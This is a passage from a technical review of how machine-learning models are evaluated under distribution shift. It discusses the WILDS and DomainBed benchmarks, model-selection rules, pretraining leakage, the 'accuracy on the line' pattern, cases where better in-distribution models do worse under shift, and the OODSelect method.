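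A drop in worst-group accuracy can compare two different groups, because the group with the lowest score may change under the shift. This happens in FMoW, where the model must name the type of building or land use in a satellite image. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Africa has the lowest accuracy of any region on the newer images, at 32.3 percent, but it was among the best regions on the older ones, at 69.1 percent. Worst-region accuracy therefore fell by 26.0 points, while accuracy on African images fell by 36.8 points.

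Koh and colleagues also describe a case where the drop in accuracy appears to be almost entirely a difficulty gap. They trained models to predict whether pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups or locations did not reduce the disparities. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data for these groups and locations were noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and they left the dataset out of WILDS.

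Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, go further and attribute a drop to three causes. The new data may contain more examples of a kind that was common in training but hard, the relationship between features and outcomes may have changed, or the model may do badly on examples that were rare or absent in training. The last two causes would both mostly count towards the transfer gap above, but more varied training inputs should help with unfamiliar examples, while a changed relationship probably requires new labels.

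### How other choices change the drop

The validation set used to choose models also affects the measured drop. For their main results, Koh and colleagues chose training settings and stopping points by accuracy on a validation set from additional OOD domains, such as the fourth Camelyon17 hospital. When they used an ID validation set instead, Camelyon17's ID accuracy rose from 93.2 to 98.7 percent and its OOD accuracy fell from 70.3 to 65.8 percent. The drop therefore grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points with the same data and type of network. In the main results, the drop on the fourth hospital was only 8.3 points, but that figure is optimistic because they had used this hospital to choose the models.

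On iWildCam, the choice of measure has a similar effect. Macro F1 falls by 16.0 points, but accuracy falls by only 4.1, from 75.7 to 71.6 percent. About a third of the photographs contain no animal, and a model can get many of those right at a new location while failing on rare species. Even assigning cameras at random does not make the test sets equally hard. Accuracy on the 32 validation cameras was 62.7 percent, 19.8 points below the ID validation figure.

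The CivilComments drop is the difference between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. The model is less accurate on toxic comments because most of the training comments are not toxic. When Koh and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0 to 69.2 percent and average accuracy fell from 92.2 to 89.8 percent. This shrank the gap from 36.2 to 20.6 points without using any information about demographic groups. Much of the original gap therefore came from the imbalance between labels. The rest may include real differences in difficulty. For instance, people may disagree more about what counts as toxic when a comment mentions certain groups. Koh and colleagues could not check this with a test-to-test comparison because the groups were too small. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4 percent of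 the training data.

### DomainBed and its model-selection rules

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on several domains so that it works on one it has never seen. By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for it, but they tested them with different networks and datasets, and some did not explain how they had chosen their settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions.

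The first version of DomainBed covers ERM, eight specialized methods and seven image datasets, each divided into domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. A network is trained on three of these domains and tested on the fourth, and this is repeated until each domain has been the test domain once. The dataset's score is the average of the four OOD accuracies.

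Before each test, someone has to choose a model, which includes settings such as the learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this part of the learning problem and say that anyone who proposes a method should also specify how to choose its settings. They compare three rules, each of which selects from 20 random combinations of settings:

- **Training-domain validation** holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on these images. This works well if the new domain resembles the old ones.
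- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** sets aside each training domain in turn, trains on the others and picks the settings that do best on average on the domains set aside. The chosen settings then serve to train a final model on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation**, or the "oracle" rule, picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, because the domain is supposed to be unseen.

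The table gives ERM's average OOD accuracy (in percent) under each rule. The last row gives the highest overall average that any special method reached.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How a digit's colour relates to its label | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
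| PACS | Artistic style | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| VLCS | Source collection of the photographs | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images, photographs | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, including quick drawings | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| **ERM, average** | | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| **Best special method, average** | | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

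Under every rule, the best special method beat ERM by less than a point. ERM also outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7 percent, compared with 84.5 for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images, carefully chosen settings and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They accept that some of the special methods might also improve with these techniques, but their result shows that many earlier gains came from comparing new methods with weak versions of ERM.

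The averages hide one large difference. On Colored MNIST under the oracle rule, a method called invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scores 70.2 percent and ERM 58.5. Under training-domain validation, IRM scores 51.8 and ERM 52.0. IRM looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every domain, so it can help when colour is misleading, but only if someone already knows enough about the test domain to choose the right settings. (Whether the other datasets test for such spurious correlations at all is disputed.)

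Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of training-domain validation over leave-one-out. Without it, ERM would average 69.5 percent under training-domain validation and 68.7 percent under leave-one-out. This smaller gap is easier to reconcile with WILDS, where validation on unfamiliar domains did as well as ID validation or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because WILDS has many more domains, while DomainBed has a few that can be very unlike each other. With only three training domains, leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data.

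### What an OOD score alone leaves open

On PACS, ERM scores 97.8 percent on photographs and 79.1 percent on sketches, each time without having trained on that domain. The lower score may mean that the network transfers badly to sketches, or that sketches are hard to recognise even for a network trained on them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the sketch accuracy of a network trained on sketches. Without any in-distribution figure, readers also can't calculate a drop or a retention ratio.

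Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM's accuracy is "as good as it gets", and how anyone could establish an upper bound on OOD performance. A mixed-to-test figure would show how accurate one network could be if it were trained on every domain, though it would not be a strict upper bound.

An OOD score on its own also makes it impossible to tell a robustness gain from a general one. The WILDS results on iWildCam include both figures, so they show what can happen:

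| Training method | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 10.7 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 7.3 |

CORAL, which pushes the network's internal features to have similar statistics in every domain, does slightly better than ERM on new cameras and worse on familiar ones. Its ID scores varied enough between runs that the disadvantage on familiar cameras is uncertain. Someone who plans to add cameras might choose CORAL, but ERM is the better choice for someone who will keep using the old ones. IRM has the smallest drop only because it does badly everywhere. The OOD column alone would show that IRM was a poor choice, but not that CORAL might be less accurate than ERM on familiar cameras.

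*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) reports an average OOD accuracy of 62.2 percent for ERM on PACS, more than 23 points below the DomainBed figure for the same method and dataset. The difference is probably due in large part to the paper's use of a network whose internal features stayed frozen during training. But the results table omits ID accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether freezing the features made the network worse at recognising images in general or only worse at transferring to new styles.

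### Leakage from pretraining and model selection

DomainBed's larger networks are pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and several of the test domains also consist of photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this pretraining gives the networks information about domains that are supposed to be unseen.

They tested the idea by comparing two ways of using a pretrained ResNet-50. One trains only the final layer, so it relies heavily on what the network learned from ImageNet. The other trains the whole network on the benchmark's training domains, and should normally do better if there are enough data. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

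| Test domain and pretraining | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home photographs, ImageNet labels | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| PACS photographs, ImageNet labels | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS sketches, ImageNet labels | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home average, ImageNet labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Office-Home average, no labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4 | 57.3 |

Training the rest of the network adds 31 points on sketches but brings no benefit on photographs. On PACS and Office-Home, the final-layer method generally did better the more a domain resembled ImageNet. Its advantage on Office-Home disappeared with MoCo-v2, which pretrains on images without using their labels.

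This is good evidence that some DomainBed scores depend more on ImageNet than on the training domains. It is weaker evidence of leakage, because training a whole network can also damage general features that were already good, an explanation that Yu, Zhang and colleagues mention. The dependence is a problem when comparing methods that are supposed to learn from several domains, so those comparisons should limit the help from pretraining. Someone who plans to use a pretrained network anyway has more reason to test it as it is.

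Model selection can also leak information about the test domains. Even researchers who use training-domain validation can narrow the range of settings after seeing test results. To estimate the possible gain, Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared models chosen by ID validation with models chosen by test accuracy. With one test domain at a time, choosing by test accuracy gained between 0.07 and 1.26 points, depending on the group of domains. These gains are small, but so are the differences between most methods in DomainBed. When a single choice of settings had to serve three test domains, the largest gain fell to 0.72 points.

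The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes a more basic objection. It calls benchmarking domain generalisation "contradictory" because researchers repeatedly test their methods on the same "unseen" domain, so it does not remain unseen. The same worry about repeated testing led Recht and colleagues to rebuild the ImageNet test set, but a dataset with four domains offers few replacement domains.

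Yu, Zhang and colleagues propose changing the protocol so that networks start either from random weights or from pretraining without labels, and each trained model is tested on several domains. They applied both changes to DomainNet and to NICO++, a dataset of 60 classes against backgrounds such as grass and water, holding out two domains at a time. The smaller datasets have only four domains, so they still held out one there. They also cut the number of networks per test from 60 to 12 by searching fewer settings.

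Some rankings changed a lot. With a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, the method RSC rose from seventh of ten to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. ERM stayed sixth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, came first under both the old and new protocols, beating ERM by 3.3 points each time. DomainBed's early finding that nothing clearly beats ERM therefore no longer holds.

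The changes in rank look larger than the differences in accuracy behind them. On a leaderboard for a larger network, second and seventh place are only 0.4 points apart. One method, MMD, rose five places with the ResNet-50, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues had also changed its range of settings because it otherwise failed to learn, so its new rank is weak evidence about leakage. Their leaderboards compare methods' accuracy on new domains more fairly, but they don't show how much accuracy falls on a new domain because they leave out ID accuracy.

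### How researchers use the benchmarks now

Recent work on new training methods still largely follows the original DomainBed protocol. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses five of the DomainBed datasets, training-domain validation and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the starting point that Yu, Zhang and colleagues wanted to replace. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also uses training-domain validation, holding back a fifth of each training domain to choose models. It scores each dataset by the mean accuracy over the target domains, and it also tests on iWildCam from WILDS, which has many more domains.

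Other projects have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal or extended it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) provides 1,444 trained models for testing methods that predict OOD performance. It holds out groups of domains on DomainNet and NICO++ and includes networks pretrained with and without labels. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) applies DomainBed's approach to models that combine several types of input, using the same networks, data splits and selection rules across nine methods.

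Researchers who adapt large pretrained models more often report both ID and OOD results on WILDS, but they do not always use the same metric for both. For FMoW, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports average accuracy on the ID images and worst-region accuracy on the OOD images. In Koh and colleagues' results, the gap between those two measures is 27.4 points, while average accuracy fell by only 6.7 points. For iWildCam, *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports accuracy instead of macro F1. In the original WILDS results, the drop in accuracy was about a quarter as large as the drop in macro F1.

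*FML-bench* (2026) uses Colored MNIST from DomainBed as a task for AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agents must improve accuracy on unseen domains "while maintaining in-domain accuracy". Checking whether they have succeeded requires the in-distribution accuracy, which DomainBed's own results tables omit.

### Why the ID figure is often missing

The most serious obstacle is a lack of labelled data from the target. A company that wants to use its model in a new hospital may have only a few labelled scans from there. It can use each scan either to estimate OOD accuracy or to train a second model for comparison, but not both. In one WILDS dataset, on molecular properties, every test domain contains a single molecule, so a mixed-to-test comparison is impossible.

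Compute is another reason to omit the comparison. A mixed-to-test figure requires training at least one more model for each target, and usually several because results vary between runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for their study even without this comparison.

Leaderboards also give researchers little reason to report ID results. DomainBed ranks methods by average OOD accuracy, and even WILDS does not use its ID test sets in the official evaluation, although Koh and colleagues encourage researchers to report both figures. OOD accuracy is enough to rank methods on a fixed target, but not to explain why one method did better or to predict what would happen on a different target.

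Neither missing labels nor extra work can explain why DomainBed omits the ID comparison. Every domain has labels, and researchers who use training-domain validation already calculate each model's accuracy on held-out images from its training domains. They could report this train-to-train figure with a note that it is slightly too high because they used it to choose the model. They could also get something close to a mixed-to-test figure without training anything new. In PACS, for example, the network tested on cartoons is trained on photographs, art and sketches. Researchers could compare its accuracy on held-out sketches with that of the network trained on every domain except sketches.

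## Accuracy on the line: when in-distribution accuracy predicts the rest

Researchers could safely report only one of a model's two accuracies, in-distribution or under shift, if they could calculate the other from it. On ImageNetV2 they nearly can, because models' accuracies on the old and new images fall close to a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern on many datasets and for many kinds of model, and researchers now call it accuracy on the line. Later studies found shifts with no such line, and others where models that do better in distribution do worse under shift.

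### The line across datasets and models

Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 trained models, including neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the first and plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy. Both axes use the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes about 2. The lines were much straighter on this scale than with untransformed accuracy.

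| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repetition of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
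| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Most of these fits are very tight, but the one at 0.536 is loose. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, training it for longer or using as little as 1 percent of the training images moved it along the line.

Older theory gave little reason to expect this. It typically shows that the two accuracies differ by no more than some measure of distance between the distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 80 percent ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 50 to 100 percent.

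Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from WILDS, models with 95 percent ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise also gave a poor fit.

Pretraining sometimes changed the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2, but on iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR images without any training on CIFAR-10 followed their own line, with smaller drops. Since nothing in their training favoured CIFAR-10 images over CIFAR-10.2 images, Miller and colleagues infer that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10. The rest probably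 comes from CIFAR-10.2 being harder for current methods.

### A Gaussian account of the line

To show how a line could arise, Miller and colleagues analyse an artificial problem with two equally common labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs for each label form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, centred at $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread to

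$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed positive numbers and $\Delta$ is a random direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its ID accuracy is $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert))$. Substituting the shifted values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

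The first term is a straight line on the probit scale with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Only the second term can separate two classifiers with the same ID accuracy, and it is small when $d$ is large, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its size is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

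One simulation in the paper uses $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $d=100{,}000$. With these values, the line predicts that a classifier with 80 percent ID accuracy will have 72.2 percent accuracy under shift, and that one with 90 percent will have 81.5 percent. If $\sigma=1$, the second classifier's accuracy under shift has at least a 95 percent chance of being within about 0.1 percentage points of the prediction. With only 100 dimensions, the margin for the same probability would be almost 4 points.

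The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose $\Delta$ to lower its accuracy, and pretraining data that contain information about the shift can lift a model above the line. The derivation also assumes that the clouds keep their shape, which Miller and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in every direction, and 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images.

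That experiment is good evidence that covariance matters, but the theory does not explain why real shifts, such as new cameras, should act like a random direction. If models rely on a feature that the shift reverses, the shift is not independent of the models, and the argument for a line fails.

### The tempting inference

If OOD accuracy depends only on ID accuracy, developers could choose the model with the best ID score without collecting shifted data. Miller and colleagues describe this use of the line, but only for shifts where the line is known to hold. They say researchers should not work only on ID accuracy, partly because some shifts have no line.

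Even when models fall close to the line, ID accuracy is a poor guide to which of two similar models will do better under shift. Suppose a group of models has OOD accuracies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the line has a slope of about one in ordinary percentages. With the $R^2$ of 0.984 from the satellite images, models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Assume that this scatter is normal and independent. If two models are one point apart in ID accuracy, the one with higher ID accuracy has about a 71 percent chance of also having higher OOD accuracy. With the $R^2$ of 0.881 from the pretrained iWildCam models, the chance is about 58 percent.

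Developers also need labelled shifted data to find the line's slope and height, though some researchers use related patterns to estimate accuracy without labels. A model can also rise above the line by getting worse. In the simulation above, a classifier with 95 percent ID accuracy should have 87.5 percent under shift. If it answers half of all inputs by flipping a coin, its accuracies fall to 72.5 and 68.8 percent. The line predicts only 66.2 percent under shift for that ID accuracy, so the classifier now has 2.6 points of effective robustness.

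A second inference is that if gains in ID accuracy always bring gains under shift, models do not seem to depend much on spurious correlations, which are features that predict the label in training but mislead elsewhere. Both inferences would be safer if the linear trend held almost universally.

### Four patterns in 172 pairs

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested this on a much wider range of shifts. From 36 datasets they formed 172 pairs, each with one dataset for training and ID testing and another for OOD testing. They took nine network designs pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned over 31,000 networks, which means that they trained the pretrained networks further on the new task. Some had the full training set and others as few as ten images per class. The plots of ID against OOD accuracy had four typical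 shapes:

| Pattern | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Varies | Rises with ID accuracy |
| Vertical line | Almost the same for all models, usually near 100% | Varies widely |
| Flat line | Varies | Very low for all models |
| No clear trend | Varies | Varies, with hardly any relation to ID accuracy |

Higher ID accuracy predicts higher accuracy under shift only in the rising-line pattern, which appeared on only some of the dataset pairs. In the vertical pattern, many models fit the training data but behave differently on shifted data, as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks did. Wenzel and colleagues argue against the explanation that the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, because the same designs should then come out best on every shifted dataset, whereas the order looked largely random.

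They still recommend maximising ID accuracy. It predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure available from a single dataset, including calibration error and accuracy on corrupted images. They also never found a trend of OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose, so choosing the model with the best ID score might not help but did not seem to do systematic harm. Accuracy on a different shifted dataset for the same task was an even better predictor, so collecting one shifted test set is worthwhile for developers who can, even if it does not match the eventual use exactly.

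### When better models do worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the way earlier researchers chose their models led them to miss cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. For their main evidence, they took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Using ten new seeds for each network gave them 1,000 ordinary ERM models.

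In nearly every group of models that shared a frozen network, OOD accuracy fell as longer training raised ID accuracy. The ID accuracies differed only slightly, so the pattern was sometimes hard to see without enlarging the plots. Teney and colleagues then trained sets of 24 classifiers at once, with a penalty that pushed each one to rely on different features, and these models covered a much wider range of accuracies. In some groups, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, which suggests that beyond that point the models were fitting details specific to the training hospitals.

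To show how other researchers could have missed this, Teney and colleagues plotted all ten groups together, using only the ERM models that had trained for all ten passes. A vertical line replaced the falling lines, as in Wenzel and colleagues' results. Fixing the training length had removed variation along each falling line, and the differences between the frozen networks hid any that remained.

Choosing models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. If researchers keep only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy, they discard any version with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark paper that reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy after tuning every method for ID performance. All its methods had reached 98 to 99 percent ID accuracy, so a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

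Colored MNIST is an extreme case. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026), which proposes a new method for such cases, reports that when the rule linking colour to label is reversed in the test domain, every earlier method gets about 10 percent accuracy with training-domain validation, far below chance. The models follow the colour rule, which works in training but is almost always wrong in the test domain. The other two domains do not cause this collapse, so ERM's 52.0 percent average in DomainBed probably hides a similar failure.

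Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, using ordinary training methods. One was waterbirds, where the background of a photograph is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Their results show that falling lines do occur in practice, but they say they can't estimate how common such lines are. The trade-off on Camelyon17 can also be avoided. Other researchers have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments by building in knowledge of the task.

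### Which shifts expose a spurious correlation

A model can rely on a spurious correlation and still benefit from it under shift. In this invented example, a linear classifier has two features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first feature is reliable, with an average of 1 for one label and −1 for the other, both before and after the shift. The second is equally informative in training, but the shift changes its strength. The table compares a classifier that uses only the reliable feature with one that weights both equally.

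| Data | Strength of the second feature | Reliable feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 1 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Slightly weakened | 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Uninformative | 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| Reversed | −1 | 84.1% | 50.0% |

At a strength of 0.5, the classifier that uses both features loses 6.5 points but is still the better one. Relying on the second feature becomes a disadvantage only when the strength falls below about 0.41. On a benchmark with the milder shift, the classifier would score higher by using a feature that could greatly reduce its accuracy elsewhere.

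Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, state that a dataset is a reliable test when the shift reverses the non-causal correlations or makes their signal weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test for such reliance but its shift does not meet the conditions.

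Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well at any hospital that treats patients before taking such images. A test set can expose this problem only if it includes collapsed lungs without tubes, or tubes without collapsed lungs.

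Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading benchmarks, including datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They judged only a few to be well specified. To find more, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the circumstances in which people collect data. They also applied their test to CivilComments and found that spurious correlations are a concern there too. Colored MNIST meets the reversal condition by design. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already distinguished what it calls diversity shift, where the domains look different, from correlation shift, where the link between a feature and the label changes. It contrasted Colored MNIST with the many datasets dominated by diversity shift.

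If a valid test of spurious correlations cannot have a line, then a dataset with one is not a valid test of them. A dataset without a line is not necessarily a valid test either. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, for example, spoils the line without reversing any feature. Reversing a feature can make the line slope downward, but so can noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows.

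Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" also depends on the purpose of the test. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy follow a line on FMoW, but a satellite company can still use the benchmark to learn how much accuracy falls on newer images. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues apply the word to benchmarks with a rising line. Teney and colleagues use it in nearly the opposite sense, for cases where ordinary training favours the wrong features and so produces a falling line.

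### OODSelect

A rising line for a whole test set can conceal a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method called OODSelect to find such parts. It works as follows:

1. Train between several hundred and several thousand varied models on the ID domains, and measure each model's ID accuracy.
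2. Record which of the shifted examples each model gets right.
3. Fix a subset size $S$ and give each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Use 60 percent of the models to adjust the weights by gradient descent, so as to minimise
$$\mathrm{corr}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\bigr)+\lambda\Bigl(S-\sum_j s_j\Bigr)^2.$$
4. Use another 20 percent of the models to choose the best version of the selection, and the last 20 percent to calculate the final correlation.

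The first term in the formula is the correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset close to the intended size. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search for many subset sizes and counted a correlation of about −0.3 or lower as inverse. The table shows the largest inverse subset they report for each benchmark. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers.

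| Benchmark | Classes | Correlation on the full set | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 5 | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
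| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 2 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 10 | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 7 | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The most striking result is for chest X-rays, where the models had to classify images from a hospital system absent from the training data as normal or abnormal. For a subset of 30,000 images, 42 percent of the total, the correlation was −0.99 by both measures. The evidence for PACS is weak, since its largest inverse subset is small and only just reaches −0.3. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may be responsible for the negative figures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged.

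The high correlations for the full Camelyon17 sets look inconsistent with the results of Miller and colleagues, who found no line there. The two teams trained different models and probably held out different hospitals. Including some very poor models can also greatly raise the ordinary correlation, even if there is no clear trend among the good models. This may have happened with hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the full set is only 0.48.

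### Whether the search creates what it finds

One objection is that anyone who searches thousands of examples for an inverse subset will find one. Before probit scaling, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on a subset is the average of the covariances between ID accuracy and correctness on each example. Finding an inverse subset therefore only requires collecting enough examples that better models get wrong more often than worse models do. With a limited number of models, some examples will show this pattern by chance.

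The negative correlation persisted in the last 20 percent of models, which were held out, and this largely rules out the possibility that the search only fit chance patterns in the first 60 percent. Related designs, such as two sizes of ResNet, could share the same chance patterns, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also selected images with some families of networks and tested the selection on others. The correlation changed in strength, but their conclusions held. Random subsets, by contrast, mostly kept the positive correlation of the full set.

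It is harder to show that spurious correlations are the cause, because wrong labels can also produce an inverse subset, even if no model relies on a misleading feature. If some of the X-rays are mislabeled, a good model will give the correct diagnosis and be marked wrong, while a model that guesses will be marked right half the time. The effect should be strongest in tasks with two classes, where guessing succeeds most often, and three of the four largest inverse subsets come from such tasks.

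Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues try to rule out general difficulty, including label noise, by examining the examples that models most often misclassify. Accuracy on these examples usually has a near-zero correlation with ID accuracy, and for the 7,500 most misclassified chest X-rays the correlation was even −0.44. But if almost every model fails on an example, the correlation has to be near zero, so this control provides little information about examples that only the better models get wrong.

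Their test of vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, is more helpful. These models were not trained specifically on the ID domains, and their accuracy on the selected subsets rose with ID accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.62. Wrong labels should have lowered the scores of the better vision-language models too, so the result suggests that the inverse pattern comes at least partly from what the other models learned in the ID domains. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that vision-language models are robust, since both sets of images may be unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data.

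The subsets also have some structure. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, and the X-ray subset has a higher share of patients with a group of conditions affecting the lining around the lungs (68 percent, compared with 61 percent in the full set). This modest difference does not identify the feature that misled the models. The team also used language models to describe how the selected photographs differed from the rest, but the descriptions were too inconsistent to show what the difference was.

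Better models could still do better on many of the 55,000 X-rays that make up the 77 percent, because the negative result is an average over those images. A correlation also does not measure how far accuracy falls. It could be close to −1 even if a rise of 20 points in ID accuracy always came with a loss of only half a point on the subset.

A failed search also doesn't prove that no inverse subset exists. For hospital 4, the search found a subset of 5,000 images with a correlation of −0.99, but the subset of 2,500 it found had a correlation of 0.07. Some half of the larger subset would almost certainly have had a negative correlation too, so the search for 2,500 images almost certainly missed an inverse subset. One version of the paper's abstract says that the usual rising line is "often" an artefact of averaging over different kinds of example. The abstract in the conference proceedings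 says that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

### What a strong line licenses

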